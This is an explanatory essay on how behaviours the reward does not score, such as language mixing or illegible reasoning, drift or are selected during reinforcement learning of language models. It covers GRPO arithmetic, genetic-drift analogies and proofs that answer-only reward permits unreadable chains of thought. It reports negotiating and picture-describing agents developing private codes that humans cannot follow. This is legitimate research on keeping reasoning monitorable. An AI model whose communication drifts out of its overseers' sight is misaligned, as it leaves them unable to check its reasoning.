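# Neutral drift of unconstrained behaviours during reinforcement learning

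## What reward leaves unconstrained, and the comparison with genetic drift

DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the output followed a required format, but *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model came to mix English and Chinese in the reasoning it wrote before its answers.

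Changes in behaviours that the reward doesn't directly target have several possible causes. One is neutral drift, in which a behaviour that has no effect on reward becomes more or less common by chance, because training uses a limited random sample of the model's outputs. The term comes from population genetics, where drift means a chance change in how common a gene variant is. The rival explanation is selection, in which outputs that show the behaviour earn more reward, if only indirectly. The two are easy to confuse, but repeating the training should help distinguish them, because selection should push the behaviour in the same direction each time, while drift should make it more common in some runs and less common in others.

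### One training step

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every possible output. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, is called the policy. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. For a reasoning model, it consists of reasoning text, called the chain of thought, followed by a final answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker sets the reward, for example by comparing the answer with a known solution or running code against test cases. Usually the checker scores only the final answer.

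DeepSeek used an RL method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against others for the same prompt. Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for one mathematics problem and three of them are correct. Each correct rollout earns 1 and each wrong one 0. (If all eight follow the required format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and makes no difference to the comparison.) The advantage of rollout *i* is

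A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and a wrong one has −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. The update raises the probability of the three correct rollouts and lowers that of the five wrong ones. If all eight had been correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the reward on this prompt.

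The advantage applies to the whole rollout, which is what matters most for drift. Every token in a correct rollout gets the same +1.29, whether it is part of the decisive line of algebra, a detour that led nowhere, or a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence.

GRPO also limits how far the policy moves. It clips the effect of large probability changes, and it usually includes a KL penalty for moving the policy away from a reference model, which is a fixed earlier version of the same model. The penalty uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer pulled the policy toward its starting point.

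A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activations, such as the share of Chinese words in its reasoning. If two of the eight rollouts contain Chinese, one correct and one wrong, the pushes on them add up to 1.29 − 0.77 = +0.52, so the update tends to make Chinese a little more common. If both were wrong, the sum would be −1.55 and the update would tend to make Chinese less common. A trait is neutral if it neither affects reward nor has any statistical association with it in the training rollouts. An association here is a tendency that would persist over many rollouts, not a coincidence within one group of eight. The pushes on a neutral trait average out to zero in the long run, but they need not cancel in any particular training run, and the net change that remains is called neutral drift.

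### Why an unscored behaviour changes

A behaviour may change during training for any of four reasons. The change may be due to chance, the behaviour may help the model succeed, it may accompany success without contributing to it, or training may have changed it as a side effect of altering something else in the same parameters.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long reasoning is an example of a behaviour that helps. The reward had no term for length, yet responses grew steadily longer during training while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, but DeepSeek-AI also describe something close to an intervention. Around step 8,200 they doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and performance jumped, which is decent evidence that the extra text helped the model answer correctly.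 The sudden increase in the word "wait" during the same training is harder to interpret. The word may mark a habit of rechecking that produces more correct answers, in which case the habit is useful and the word only accompanies it.

Selection is change in a trait that happens because outputs showing it earn systematically higher or lower reward. It is called hitchhiking when the reward does not target the trait, and the trait spreads because it is associated with something that does earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, built a toy policy in which selection can act on a trait only through hitchhiking. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action has a hidden quality that determines how likely it is to earn reward, and a yes-or-no trait that is not used to calculate the reward. The researchers drew the traits to correlate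 with quality to a chosen degree, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait became more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality, even though the reward was the same. In a real model, nobody can be certain that a trait such as mixing languages has no effect on getting the answer right.

Soubki and colleagues also give a plausible example of change by chance, from a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which they trained on grade-school word problems. They followed 15 internal features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations identified by a sparse autoencoder. Five of the features had almost no correlation with reward at the start. Over 20 updates, these five stayed close to their initial levels overall, though individual features moved for a while and came back. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds. A seed is the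 number that fixes a run's random choices, so runs that differ only in seed show how much results can vary by chance. The small movements look like neutral drift, but they don't prove it, because the researchers chose the features by their correlation with reward before training, and a feature with no correlation at step 0 may acquire one by step 5.

The remaining possibility is that the trait is unrelated to reward but depends on parameters that training changed for another purpose. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a "speaker" to describe one of two pictures so that a "listener" could pick it out. The speaker began as a captioning model that wrote ordinary English. When they trained its weights on the listener's success alone, it produced messages such as "it is camping camping [...] camping". The researchers attribute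 this to catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the updates that improved performance in the game overwrote what the captioning model had learned about English. The average log probability of a message under a separate language model, a measure of how natural the message looks, fell from about −8.6 to −442. When they instead froze the captioning model and trained only an added module that chose among 20 of its captions, the figure stayed near −9 or −10.

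Freezing the captioning model prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the speaker from learning to produce new messages, including garbled ones that happen to help the listener. The experiment therefore shows that the damage required changes to the shared weights. Forgetting is the most likely explanation for text as degenerate as "camping camping", but selection may also have contributed.

### Drift, selection and hitchhiking in biology

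Genetic drift is change in the frequency of an allele, or gene variant, because some individuals, by luck, leave more offspring than others. For example, half of a large bacterial colony might carry allele A and half allele B, with no difference in how well they survive. If only four bacteria live through a shortage, the chance that exactly two carry A is 6 in 16, so the proportions will probably shift even though neither allele is better. These shifts tend to be larger when fewer bacteria survive.

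Selection is change that occurs because a trait affects survival or reproduction. In a 1982 experiment, the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male long-tailed widowbirds, and these males attracted more mates. Soubki and colleagues present the bird as an analogy for hitchhiking, reasoning that a glued-on tail does not make a male fitter. It seems a better example of selection, because the tail itself attracted the mates.

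Genetic hitchhiking happens when an allele spreads because it lies close on the chromosome to a different gene that selection favours. The two are inherited together, so the allele becomes more common without improving fitness itself. A related effect occurs when one gene influences several traits. In the fox-breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959, the breeders selected only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. A breeder cannot tell from the foxes' appearance alone which of the two mechanisms produced the floppy ears.

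Biologists have argued about the relative importance of chance and selection since at least 1968, when Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the genetic changes that spread through populations are neutral. Many biologists now treat drift as the default explanation and require evidence against it before they attribute a change to selection. This practice transfers well to RL.

In the comparison with genetic drift, the frequency of an allele corresponds to the frequency of a behaviour in the model's outputs, a generation to a training update, population size to the number of rollouts, and reproductive success to advantage. On this reading, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 generations with a population of 512 (16 rollouts for each of 32 questions).

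Those numbers depend on what counts as a generation. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 updates of 512, so counting each round of sampling as a generation makes the population sixteen times larger and leaves one-sixteenth as many generations. The comparison is also inexact because rollouts have no descendants. In the colony of bacteria, the survivors make up the whole next generation, whereas training uses rollouts to adjust the model's parameters slightly and then discards them. The size of that adjustment depends on the learning rate (the setting that scales each update) as well as on the number of rollouts. A language model also gives every token some probability above zero, so a behaviour can become too rare to appear in practice but cannot strictly go extinct.

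The most serious mismatch is that a model has shared parameters rather than separate genes. An update on an algebra problem can change how the model writes about chemistry. This can't happen in the toy policy that Soubki and colleagues built. It stores a separate number for every pair of prompt and action, so an update doesn't affect prompts outside the current batch. Real models are normally like the foxes, where one underlying cause affects many traits. A behaviour that is neutral with respect to reward can therefore still move steadily in one direction because it shares parameters with something under selection, whereas genetic drift has no such direction.

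### "Language drift" from 2017 to 2020

Researchers described unrewarded changes in machine language well before reasoning models existed, and called them "language drift". Lazaridou and colleagues use the term for any case in which agents' messages diverge from human language, and the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) likens it to the way human speakers adapt to each other's conventions. Neither use implies chance, so the word "drift" is misleading in a comparison with genetic drift.

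In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) use "drift" for non-standard, ungrammatical or illegible writing by recent models. They argue that RLVR puts no optimization pressure on the chain of thought. They are right that the checker doesn't score the chain of thought, but the advantage still multiplies every token of the reasoning, so indirect pressure remains wherever a style of reasoning correlates with correct answers.

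The best-known early case comes from Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English over how to divide books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then practised by RL with a reward that depended only on the value of the deal. When the researchers updated both agents, the language diverged from English. One line that circulated in the press began "Balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained in an interview quoted by Snopes that "there was no reward to sticking to English language".

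That allowed the English to decay but doesn't explain why it did. Batra's example suggests selection, since an agent that says "the" five times might mean that it wants five copies of an item. If repetition carried such information, it helped the agents reach good deals. Chance may have played a smaller role by determining which of many equally useful codes the pair settled on. Nobody compared runs with different random seeds, which could separate the effects of selection and chance.

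The partner also mattered, because an agent that negotiates with a fixed imitator of humans has to remain intelligible to it, while two agents that learn together can adopt any convention they both follow. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one agent, and they also added an update on human dialogues after every four RL updates. Facebook said in its announcement that the training on humanlike language was meant to keep the agents from developing their own language. Lewis told Snopes that the team stopped those particular experiments and changed the set-up because it wanted bots that could talk to people. Later newspaper stories that said the project was shut down in alarm were wrong.

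In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues used picture-describing agents to measure the divergence. They separated structural drift, the loss of grammar and fluency, from semantic drift, in which words change their literal meaning (one speaker used "tree" for the ground). They also identified pragmatic drift, in which a human and the agent's partner draw different conclusions from the same message. On difficult pairs of pictures, a speaker trained from scratch on reward alone succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained with and 50% of the time with humans, the same as guessing.

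Pragmatic drift occurred even when the speaker could only choose among captions written by people. In one game it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and its partner still picked the right one. When the researchers let the image-processing parts of both agents learn too, success with the partner rose from 88% to 96% while success with humans fell from 92% to 88%. The captions were ordinary English, but the agents had attached a private meaning to them, and training reinforced that meaning because it helped the listener choose correctly. The change therefore came from selection, even though it fits the usual definition of language drift.

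## How far chance alone can move an unrewarded behaviour

Chance could plausibly move a trait from 50% to 55% of a model's outputs during training. It is a much less plausible explanation for a rise from 1% to 60%, but saying so with confidence requires an estimate of how far chance usually moves a trait. Population geneticists have had such an estimate since about 1930, and a similar calculation works for GRPO.

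### The Wright-Fisher model

The standard model of genetic drift, due to Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, describes a population of N individuals that each carry two copies of a gene, so there are 2N copies in all. The next generation consists of 2N random draws from the current copies. If a fraction p of the current copies are allele A, the new frequency has mean p and variance

p(1 − p) / 2N.

With 50 individuals and p = 0.5, the variance is 0.25/100 = 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so after one generation A will usually make up between 45% and 55% of the copies. Nothing pulls the frequency back to 50%, so the changes accumulate, and after ten generations the standard deviation is about 15 points.

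Without new mutations, one allele eventually reaches 100%, which biologists call fixation. The probability that a neutral allele reaches fixation equals its starting frequency, because the average frequency across many such populations never changes and every population ends at either 0% or 100%. If A starts at 20%, it ends at 100% in 20% of the populations.

Selection alters these odds by an amount that depends on population size. Suppose each copy of A raises an individual's fitness by s. Motoo Kimura's 1962 formula gives the probability of fixation as approximately

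(1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

An allele with a selective advantage of s = 0.001 and a starting frequency of one half has a 52.5% probability of fixation in a population of 50, and over 99.99% in a population of 5,000. Tomoko Ohta built her nearly neutral theory of 1973 on this dependence on population size. As a rule of thumb, an allele behaves as if neutral when selection on it is weaker than about 1/N, which is 0.02 in the small population and 0.0002 in the large one.

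### The same calculation for GRPO

Suppose a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, sets how often a model shows some yes-or-no trait. The frequency is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a logit of 0 means 50%, +1 means about 73% and −1 means about 27%. Let s_i be 1 if rollout *i* shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. For a group of G rollouts and a step size η, the GRPO update is

Δθ = (η/G) × Σ A_i (s_i − p).

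A rollout with a positive advantage raises θ if it shows the trait and lowers θ if it doesn't.

If the trait is neutral, a rollout's advantage gives no information about whether the rollout shows the trait. The factor s_i − p then averages zero whatever the advantage is, and so does the whole update. The variance of the update depends on the sum of the squared advantages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that sum exactly G. In the earlier example with eight rollouts, the three correct ones contribute 3 × 1.29² ≈ 5 and the five wrong ones contribute 5 × 0.77² ≈ 3, which makes 8. The variance is therefore

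Var(Δθ) = η² p(1 − p) / G.

This has the same form as the Wright-Fisher variance, with rollouts in place of gene copies. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the version for any number of alternatives and describes the effect of finite sampling as equivalent to genetic drift. One difference from biology is that a group produces no update when all its rollouts get the same reward, so the formula holds only for groups with mixed rewards, and drift stops on prompts the model always or never solves.

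With p = 0.5, G = 16 and η = 0.1, the standard deviation of one update is 0.1 × √(0.25/16) = 0.0125 logits. The typical shift from independent random steps grows with the square root of their number, so after 1,000 updates it is 0.0125 × √1,000 ≈ 0.4 logits. About two-thirds of runs would end with p between 0.4 and 0.6. If each update averages over 64 prompts that share the same logit, the typical shift falls by a factor of eight to about 0.05 logits, and p would usually stay between 0.49 and 0.51.

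Rare traits move even less. With one group of 16 per update, a trait that starts at 1% would usually end between 0.9% and 1.1% after 1,000 updates, because rollouts with the trait seldom turn up and a given change in the logit changes p less when p is near zero. Rad and colleagues model the noise as acting directly on the probabilities, which would let rare traits drift much further. The update above acts on the logit, so the smaller estimate applies to it.

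These illustrative numbers assume that one logit controls the trait, rollouts are independent, every group has mixed rewards, and there is no clipping or KL penalty. The step size of 0.1 was chosen for convenience. In a real model the trait depends on a huge number of parameters, and nobody knows what effective step size a given learning rate produces. Training also commonly uses an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, so averaging over more prompts may reduce drift by less than the calculation suggests.

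### How weak selection must be for chance to dominate

The comparison between chance and selection is on firmer ground, because the step size cancels out of it. Suppose the trait has a small correlation ρ with advantage, and the correlation stays the same throughout training. The average push per update is then ηρ√(p(1 − p)). The push grows in proportion to the number of updates T, whereas the random part grows only with √T. Dividing the total push by the typical random shift gives

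ρ × √(total number of rollouts).

Chance therefore dominates only when the correlation is weaker than about one over the square root of the number of rollouts, which is the counterpart of Ohta's rule. For 1,000 updates with 16 rollouts each, the threshold is about 0.008. If each update instead has 64 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, it is about 0.001. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 10,400 updates of 512 rollouts, or 5.3 million rollouts in total, so its threshold is near 0.0004 (somewhat higher once groups with equal rewards are left out).

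Researchers could not rule out a correlation that small by inspecting a sample of 1,000 outputs, where the sampling error is about 0.03, some 75 times the threshold. They might reasonably conclude that a trait was unrelated to reward when selection was moving it more than chance was. The argument's main weakness is that it assumes the correlation is constant. If using Chinese raises reward on some prompts and lowers it on others, or raises it only early in training, the effects partly cancel and chance accounts for a larger share of the change.

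### Updates that reinforce whatever the model sampled

GRPO subtracts a baseline, the group's average reward, from each reward. Plain policy gradient, the simplest method in this family, can run without a baseline. Its update for a trait is then (η/G) × Σ r_i (s_i − p), where r_i is the reward.

Suppose Chinese appears in 25% of a model's outputs, and all eight rollouts for a prompt are correct. On average two of them would contain Chinese, but this time three do. GRPO makes no change, since all the advantages are zero. Plain policy gradient raises the logit for Chinese by η/8, because every rewarded rollout reinforces whatever it contains. Groups with fewer than two Chinese rollouts lower it, so the average change is zero, but the logit keeps moving randomly even after the model gets everything right.

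Self-reinforcement can override a real difference in reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a choice between two actions, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. The experiment used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when it samples an unlikely action, and set the baseline to −1, so that even the worse action produced a positive signal. In 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action at three increasing step sizes. If the first few samples happen to be the worse action, its probability rises, the model samples it again, and it may never try the better one often enough to recover.

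Chung and colleagues also compared pairs of baselines that gave exactly the same variance. On a problem with three actions, some runs with the lower baseline settled on an inferior action, while every run with the higher baseline found the best one, so noisier updates cannot explain the difference. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly concludes that subtracting the policy's expected reward helps by making updates less aggressive, and that reduced variance cannot explain the benefit. GRPO's group average estimates that expected reward, so GRPO should be less likely to settle on an inferior action by chance than a method with no baseline.

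Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that natural policy gradient, when it learns from its own samples without a baseline, has some chance of converging on any available action. Ordinary policy gradient converges on the best action, though more slowly. The proofs assume a single best action, so they don't directly cover a trait that makes no difference to reward. That case can be examined by applying Chung and colleagues' update rule to two actions that both give a reward of 1. With no baseline, each sample of an action makes that action more likely, the average update is zero, and for either action there is a positive probability that the model keeps choosing it forever. With a baseline of 1, the model never changes.

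### When several solutions are equally correct

A mathematics problem may have several correct solutions that earn the same reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in the limit of endless training, a policy choosing among such solutions puts all its probability on one of them. The proof covers both plain policy gradient and GRPO, provided that the steps are small enough and there is no KL penalty. Researchers disagree about whether chance or something more systematic drives this collapse.

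Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, attribute the collapse under GRPO to chance. In their model, each update multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so the ratio between two correct solutions stays constant on average. Sampling noise then makes the ratio wander until one solution dominates. They simulated 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct, for 5,000 steps with five seeds. They defined fixation as one solution holding at least 75% of the probability and its family of similar solutions holding at least 90%. The median run reached fixation after about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, but no run reached it with batches of 64. Larger samples should slow drift, but the exact step counts are hard to interpret because the formula they list for GRPO gives every correct solution a constant score and does not show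 where the sampling noise enters.

Rad and colleagues reach a different conclusion using a model in which each solution has its own logit. A solution's logit then moves in proportion to how often the model samples it. If two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.4, a correct answer has an advantage of about 0.82. With a step size of 0.1, the average update raises the logit of the more common solution by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.82 ≈ 0.033 and that of the rarer one by about 0.016. The gap between the two logits therefore widens by about 0.016 per update, although both solutions earn the same reward.

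With 16 rollouts, the random part of the change in that gap is about 0.015 per update, so the two effects start out about equal. But over 16 updates, the systematic part adds up to roughly 0.25 and the random part to 0.06. Chance matters mainly while the solutions are about equally common, and after that the more common one keeps gaining. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports the same tendency for Dr. GRPO, a close relative of GRPO, and attributes the concentration to the optimization dynamics rather than to any difference in reward.

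An experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) fits this account. The paper used GRPO to train a small policy with three equally correct tokens to choose from. When the three started with equal probability, sampling noise made the policy collapse onto one of them. When one token started with a lead, the collapse was faster and more predictable, and a larger lead made this effect stronger. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout.

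This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which a neutral trait has no average push in either direction, because the parameters control different things. There, a single logit controlled the trait in both correct and wrong answers, and the pushes from them cancelled. Here, each solution has its own logit, so a correct solution's logit rises at a rate that depends on that solution's frequency, and nothing offsets the rise. A real language model falls somewhere between these two cases. A general habit such as mixing languages is probably closer to the single-logit case, since it can appear in any answer, while the choice between two proofs of one theorem is closer to the separate-logit case.

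### Noise with a preferred direction

Random noise can push a network steadily in one direction even when the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is exactly equal across a range of parameter settings. Neuroscientists have studied this because of representational drift, in which individual brain cells slowly change how they respond although the animal's surroundings stay the same.

In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak trained a small artificial network to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. They added random noise to every update and kept training long after the network had learned the task. Its performance stayed the same, but the proportion of units that were ever active slowly fell, and the remaining units responded more specifically to the agent's position. When they used ordinary gradient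 descent without the added noise, nothing changed once the network had learned the task.

They explain the effect with a two-parameter loss, L = (xy)². The loss is zero wherever y = 0, so every value of x is equally good there. Suppose x starts at 3 and noise moves y from 0 to 0.1. The next downhill step mostly moves y back toward zero, but it also reduces x by an amount proportional to 2xy² = 0.06. If the noise had moved y to −0.1, x would have fallen by the same amount, because y is squared. Symmetrical noise in y therefore moves x in one direction, toward the region where the loss is flatter and small disturbances raise it less.

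Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise. In all but a negligible few, the network learned quickly and then moved slowly in a consistent direction at nearly constant loss. In the simulation of another group's network, a third phase followed, in which the proportion of active units held steady while individual units kept changing what they responded to. Only this third phase resembles neutral drift.

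The direction of change depended on details such as where the noise entered. Noise in the training targets silenced fewer units than noise in the updates did. The networks were also small and had a known correct output, whereas in RL the noise comes from the model's own samples and changes as the model does. The results therefore can't be used to predict which way a language model's habits would move, but they do show that change can have a direction even when performance stays the same.

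### Comparing runs with different seeds

The most direct test for chance is to repeat a training run with several seeds and see whether the results scatter around the starting value, as expected under neutral drift, or shift together, as expected under selection. A shared direction is weak evidence of selection when there are few seeds, because three independently drifting runs have a one in four chance of all moving the same way, and five runs still have a one in sixteen chance. The size of the shift is more informative than its direction. With the scatter of 0.4 logits from the illustration above, the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.18 logits, so a shared shift of 0.1 logits would be undetectable, while one of 2 logits would be very hard to attribute to chance. Shifts are better measured in logits than in percentages, because random drift that leaves the average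 logit unchanged still slightly raises the average frequency of a rare trait.

Scatter across seeds is good evidence that chance had a large role, although selection can also produce scatter if several habits work equally well and each run settles on a different one. A shared shift is more ambiguous. It rules out undirected drift, but it could have causes other than selection. A solution that is more common at the start can become dominant in every run, noise can favour one direction, and training can change the trait as a side effect of learning something else. In Ratzon and colleagues' simulations, networks with the same settings had the same proportion of active units once the process had finished, so a comparison of seeds alone would have made the change look like selection.

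Changing how the trait relates to the reward helps separate these explanations. In Soubki and colleagues' toy policy, the average change over five seeds reversed direction when the trait's correlation with quality changed sign. If a head start or a bias in the noise had caused the change, we would not expect it to reverse with the correlation.

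## Proofs that answer-only reward permits unreadable reasoning

Even if chance moves individual traits slowly, a model's reasoning might still become unreadable over a long enough training run. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward for correct answers sets no upper limit on language drift, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example outputs, does. They also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning from more capable models. The proofs seem sound, but they support a weaker conclusion because of how drift is measured.

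### How the proofs measure drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a model π as a probability distribution over pairs of a chain of thought z and an answer y, given a prompt x. P is the corresponding distribution for people, or how likely a person would be to write each piece of reasoning and each answer. Nobody can calculate P, but the proofs only need it to be fixed. The language drift of a model is then

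LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln[P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

which is the expected KL divergence from human language to the model. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. If one solution makes up 20% of what people write and 1% of what the model writes, that solution adds 0.2 × ln 20 ≈ 0.6 to the sum.

The measure averages over human text, so it mostly reflects what the model has stopped writing and is much less sensitive to what the model writes instead. Suppose a model writes exactly like a person in 10% of its outputs and produces gibberish in the rest. Every human text then has a tenth of its usual probability, so the drift is about ln 10 ≈ 2.3. But a model that always gives the same clear and correct solution has infinite drift, because it never writes anything else that people write. The measure therefore isn't a good guide to whether people can read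 the model's reasoning.

### Theorem 1: RLVR sets no upper limit

The first theorem counts any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls as an RLVR run. For any starting model and any amount of drift, some such sequence ends with that much drift.

To prove this, Sullivan and Koller take the best answer to each prompt and the chain of thought that a person would be least likely to write. They imagine a model π* that always writes this chain of thought followed by the best answer, and blend it with the starting model π₀:

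π_n = π₀ / (n + 1) + π* × n / (n + 1).

The blend earns at least as much reward as the starting model, because π* always gives the best answer. As n grows, the probability of every other chain of thought falls toward zero and the drift goes to infinity. The drift grows slowly because every text keeps at least 1/(n + 1) of its starting probability. At n = 99, the model writes the bizarre chain of thought at least 99% of the time, but its drift exceeds the starting model's by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

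The theorem shows that some run could drift without limit, but it gives no reason to expect this of a typical run. The sequence in the proof goes from the starting model to the blend without using a training algorithm. The proof also assumes a model that can write nonsense and still give the correct answer, whereas a real reasoning model often needs its chain of thought to work the answer out. The proof doesn't depend on the text being unreadable. If π* always wrote the clearest available solution, drift would still go to infinity, because the model would stop writing all the others. GRPO can make a model collapse onto one correct solution, and this would count as unlimited drift even if that solution were written in clear English.

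Results about actual algorithms are more informative about typical runs. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) analyses several of them, including GRPO without a KL penalty, in a simplified mathematical model of reasoning. It proves that they favour chains of thought that are easy to reason through over the ones that hard problems need. *Sparse but Critical* reports that RLVR substantially changed only a small fraction of language models' next-token distributions. Neither result rules out unreadable reasoning, but both suggest that RLVR changes some things much more than others, whereas Theorem 1 allows any change that doesn't reduce reward.

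The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much a model's safety can change under RLVR with a KL constraint, and proves that safety does not decline when it is statistically independent of reward. That condition closely resembles the definition of a neutral trait, so a KL constraint should also limit neutral drift.

### Theorem 2: supervised fine-tuning does set a limit

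In SFT, the model learns from complete examples that include the reasoning, so the loss rises if the model gives the example text too little probability. Sullivan and Koller represent an SFT run as a sequence of models whose average loss on the example distribution D never rises. They prove that drift in every such run stays below a finite bound that depends on the starting model and the examples.

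The proof splits the distance between people and the model into two parts, using the identity

ln(P/π) = ln(P/D) + ln(D/π).

The first part is the distance from human language to the examples, which training can't change. The second is the distance from the examples to the model, which the loss limits. Because the loss averages over the examples while drift averages over human text, the proof converts between them by multiplying by the largest ratio of a text's probability under P to its probability under D.

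That ratio can be enormous. If people are twice as likely as the examples to use each token of some 100-token passage, the ratio for the passage is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The limit is finite but may be far too high to matter in practice, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that an SFT run may drift more than an RLVR run on the same task. SFT can also teach unreadable reasoning directly if the examples contain it. The first two theorems still establish that the SFT loss depends directly on the wording of the reasoning, while an answer-only reward doesn't.

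### Theorem 3: capping drift caps reward

The third theorem states that for every cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. The best possible policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, which this policy never does, so its drift is infinite, and the best model under any finite cap earns less reward. Mixing in a little of the best policy would raise that model's reward. Since no model under the cap can earn more than that model, the mixture must exceed the cap.

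A model can meet the theorem's conditions by changing its answers alone. A model that stops making human mistakes "drifts" on this measure, however clearly it writes. Sullivan and Koller leave open how much drift a given gain in reward requires, but the minimum is easy to calculate. The model with the least drift for its accuracy writes correct solutions in the same proportions as people do, and wrong ones likewise, and simply makes the wrong ones rarer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, use a similar construction, which reweights a starting model's outputs only as much as a given success rate requires. If people are wrong with probability h and the model with probability e, the drift is

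h ln(h/e) + (1 − h) ln[(1 − h)/(1 − e)].

On a problem that people get wrong 10% of the time, a model needs a drift of only 0.37 to reach an error rate of one in a thousand, and 1.06 to reach one in a million. At either error rate, every solution the model gives is one that a person might have written. A cap of 1.1 would therefore reduce accuracy very little on such a problem, although, as the theorem shows, a looser cap would allow slightly higher accuracy.

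Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection that only the answers need to change. They imagine a task so hard that people usually reason their way to a wrong answer. If a model kept the typical human reasoning but gave correct answers, mistaken reasoning would regularly precede correct conclusions. The words would no longer mean to the model what they mean to us, which would be a more troubling kind of language drift.

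This is a good reply to the suggestion that a model could leave its reasoning untouched, but it doesn't cover a model that replaces mistaken reasoning with correct reasoning in ordinary English, as a mathematician does when proving something new. If people get a problem right 1% of the time, a model could write as people do when they get it right and be right 99% of the time, with a drift of about 4.5. The theorem therefore doesn't show that making reasoning easier to monitor must harm performance.

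Sullivan and Koller ran no experiment to test whether it does so in practice. They cite DeepSeek, which saw lower performance after adding a reward for consistent language. However, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on a small model in which a similar reward restored the intended language without reducing accuracy.

### The experiment with three small models

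Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with SFT on three base models (models not trained to follow instructions), Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. SFT used these solutions as examples, while RLVR used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only the final answer. After searching for good settings, they ran each method with five seeds on each model, for a total of 30 runs.

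They couldn't calculate drift directly, so they measured legibility. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three small instruction-following models guess the answer from what remained, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A second measure, self-legibility, replaced the three models with the other four runs of the same model and method.

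The methods differed in accuracy, and a model that makes more mistakes might be harder to follow for that reason alone. The researchers therefore repeated each comparison using checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) with similar accuracy. In the table, legibility is the area between the RLVR and SFT curves, and a negative number means readers followed the SFT reasoning better.

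| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Legibility, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Self-legibility, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
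| Self-legibility, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

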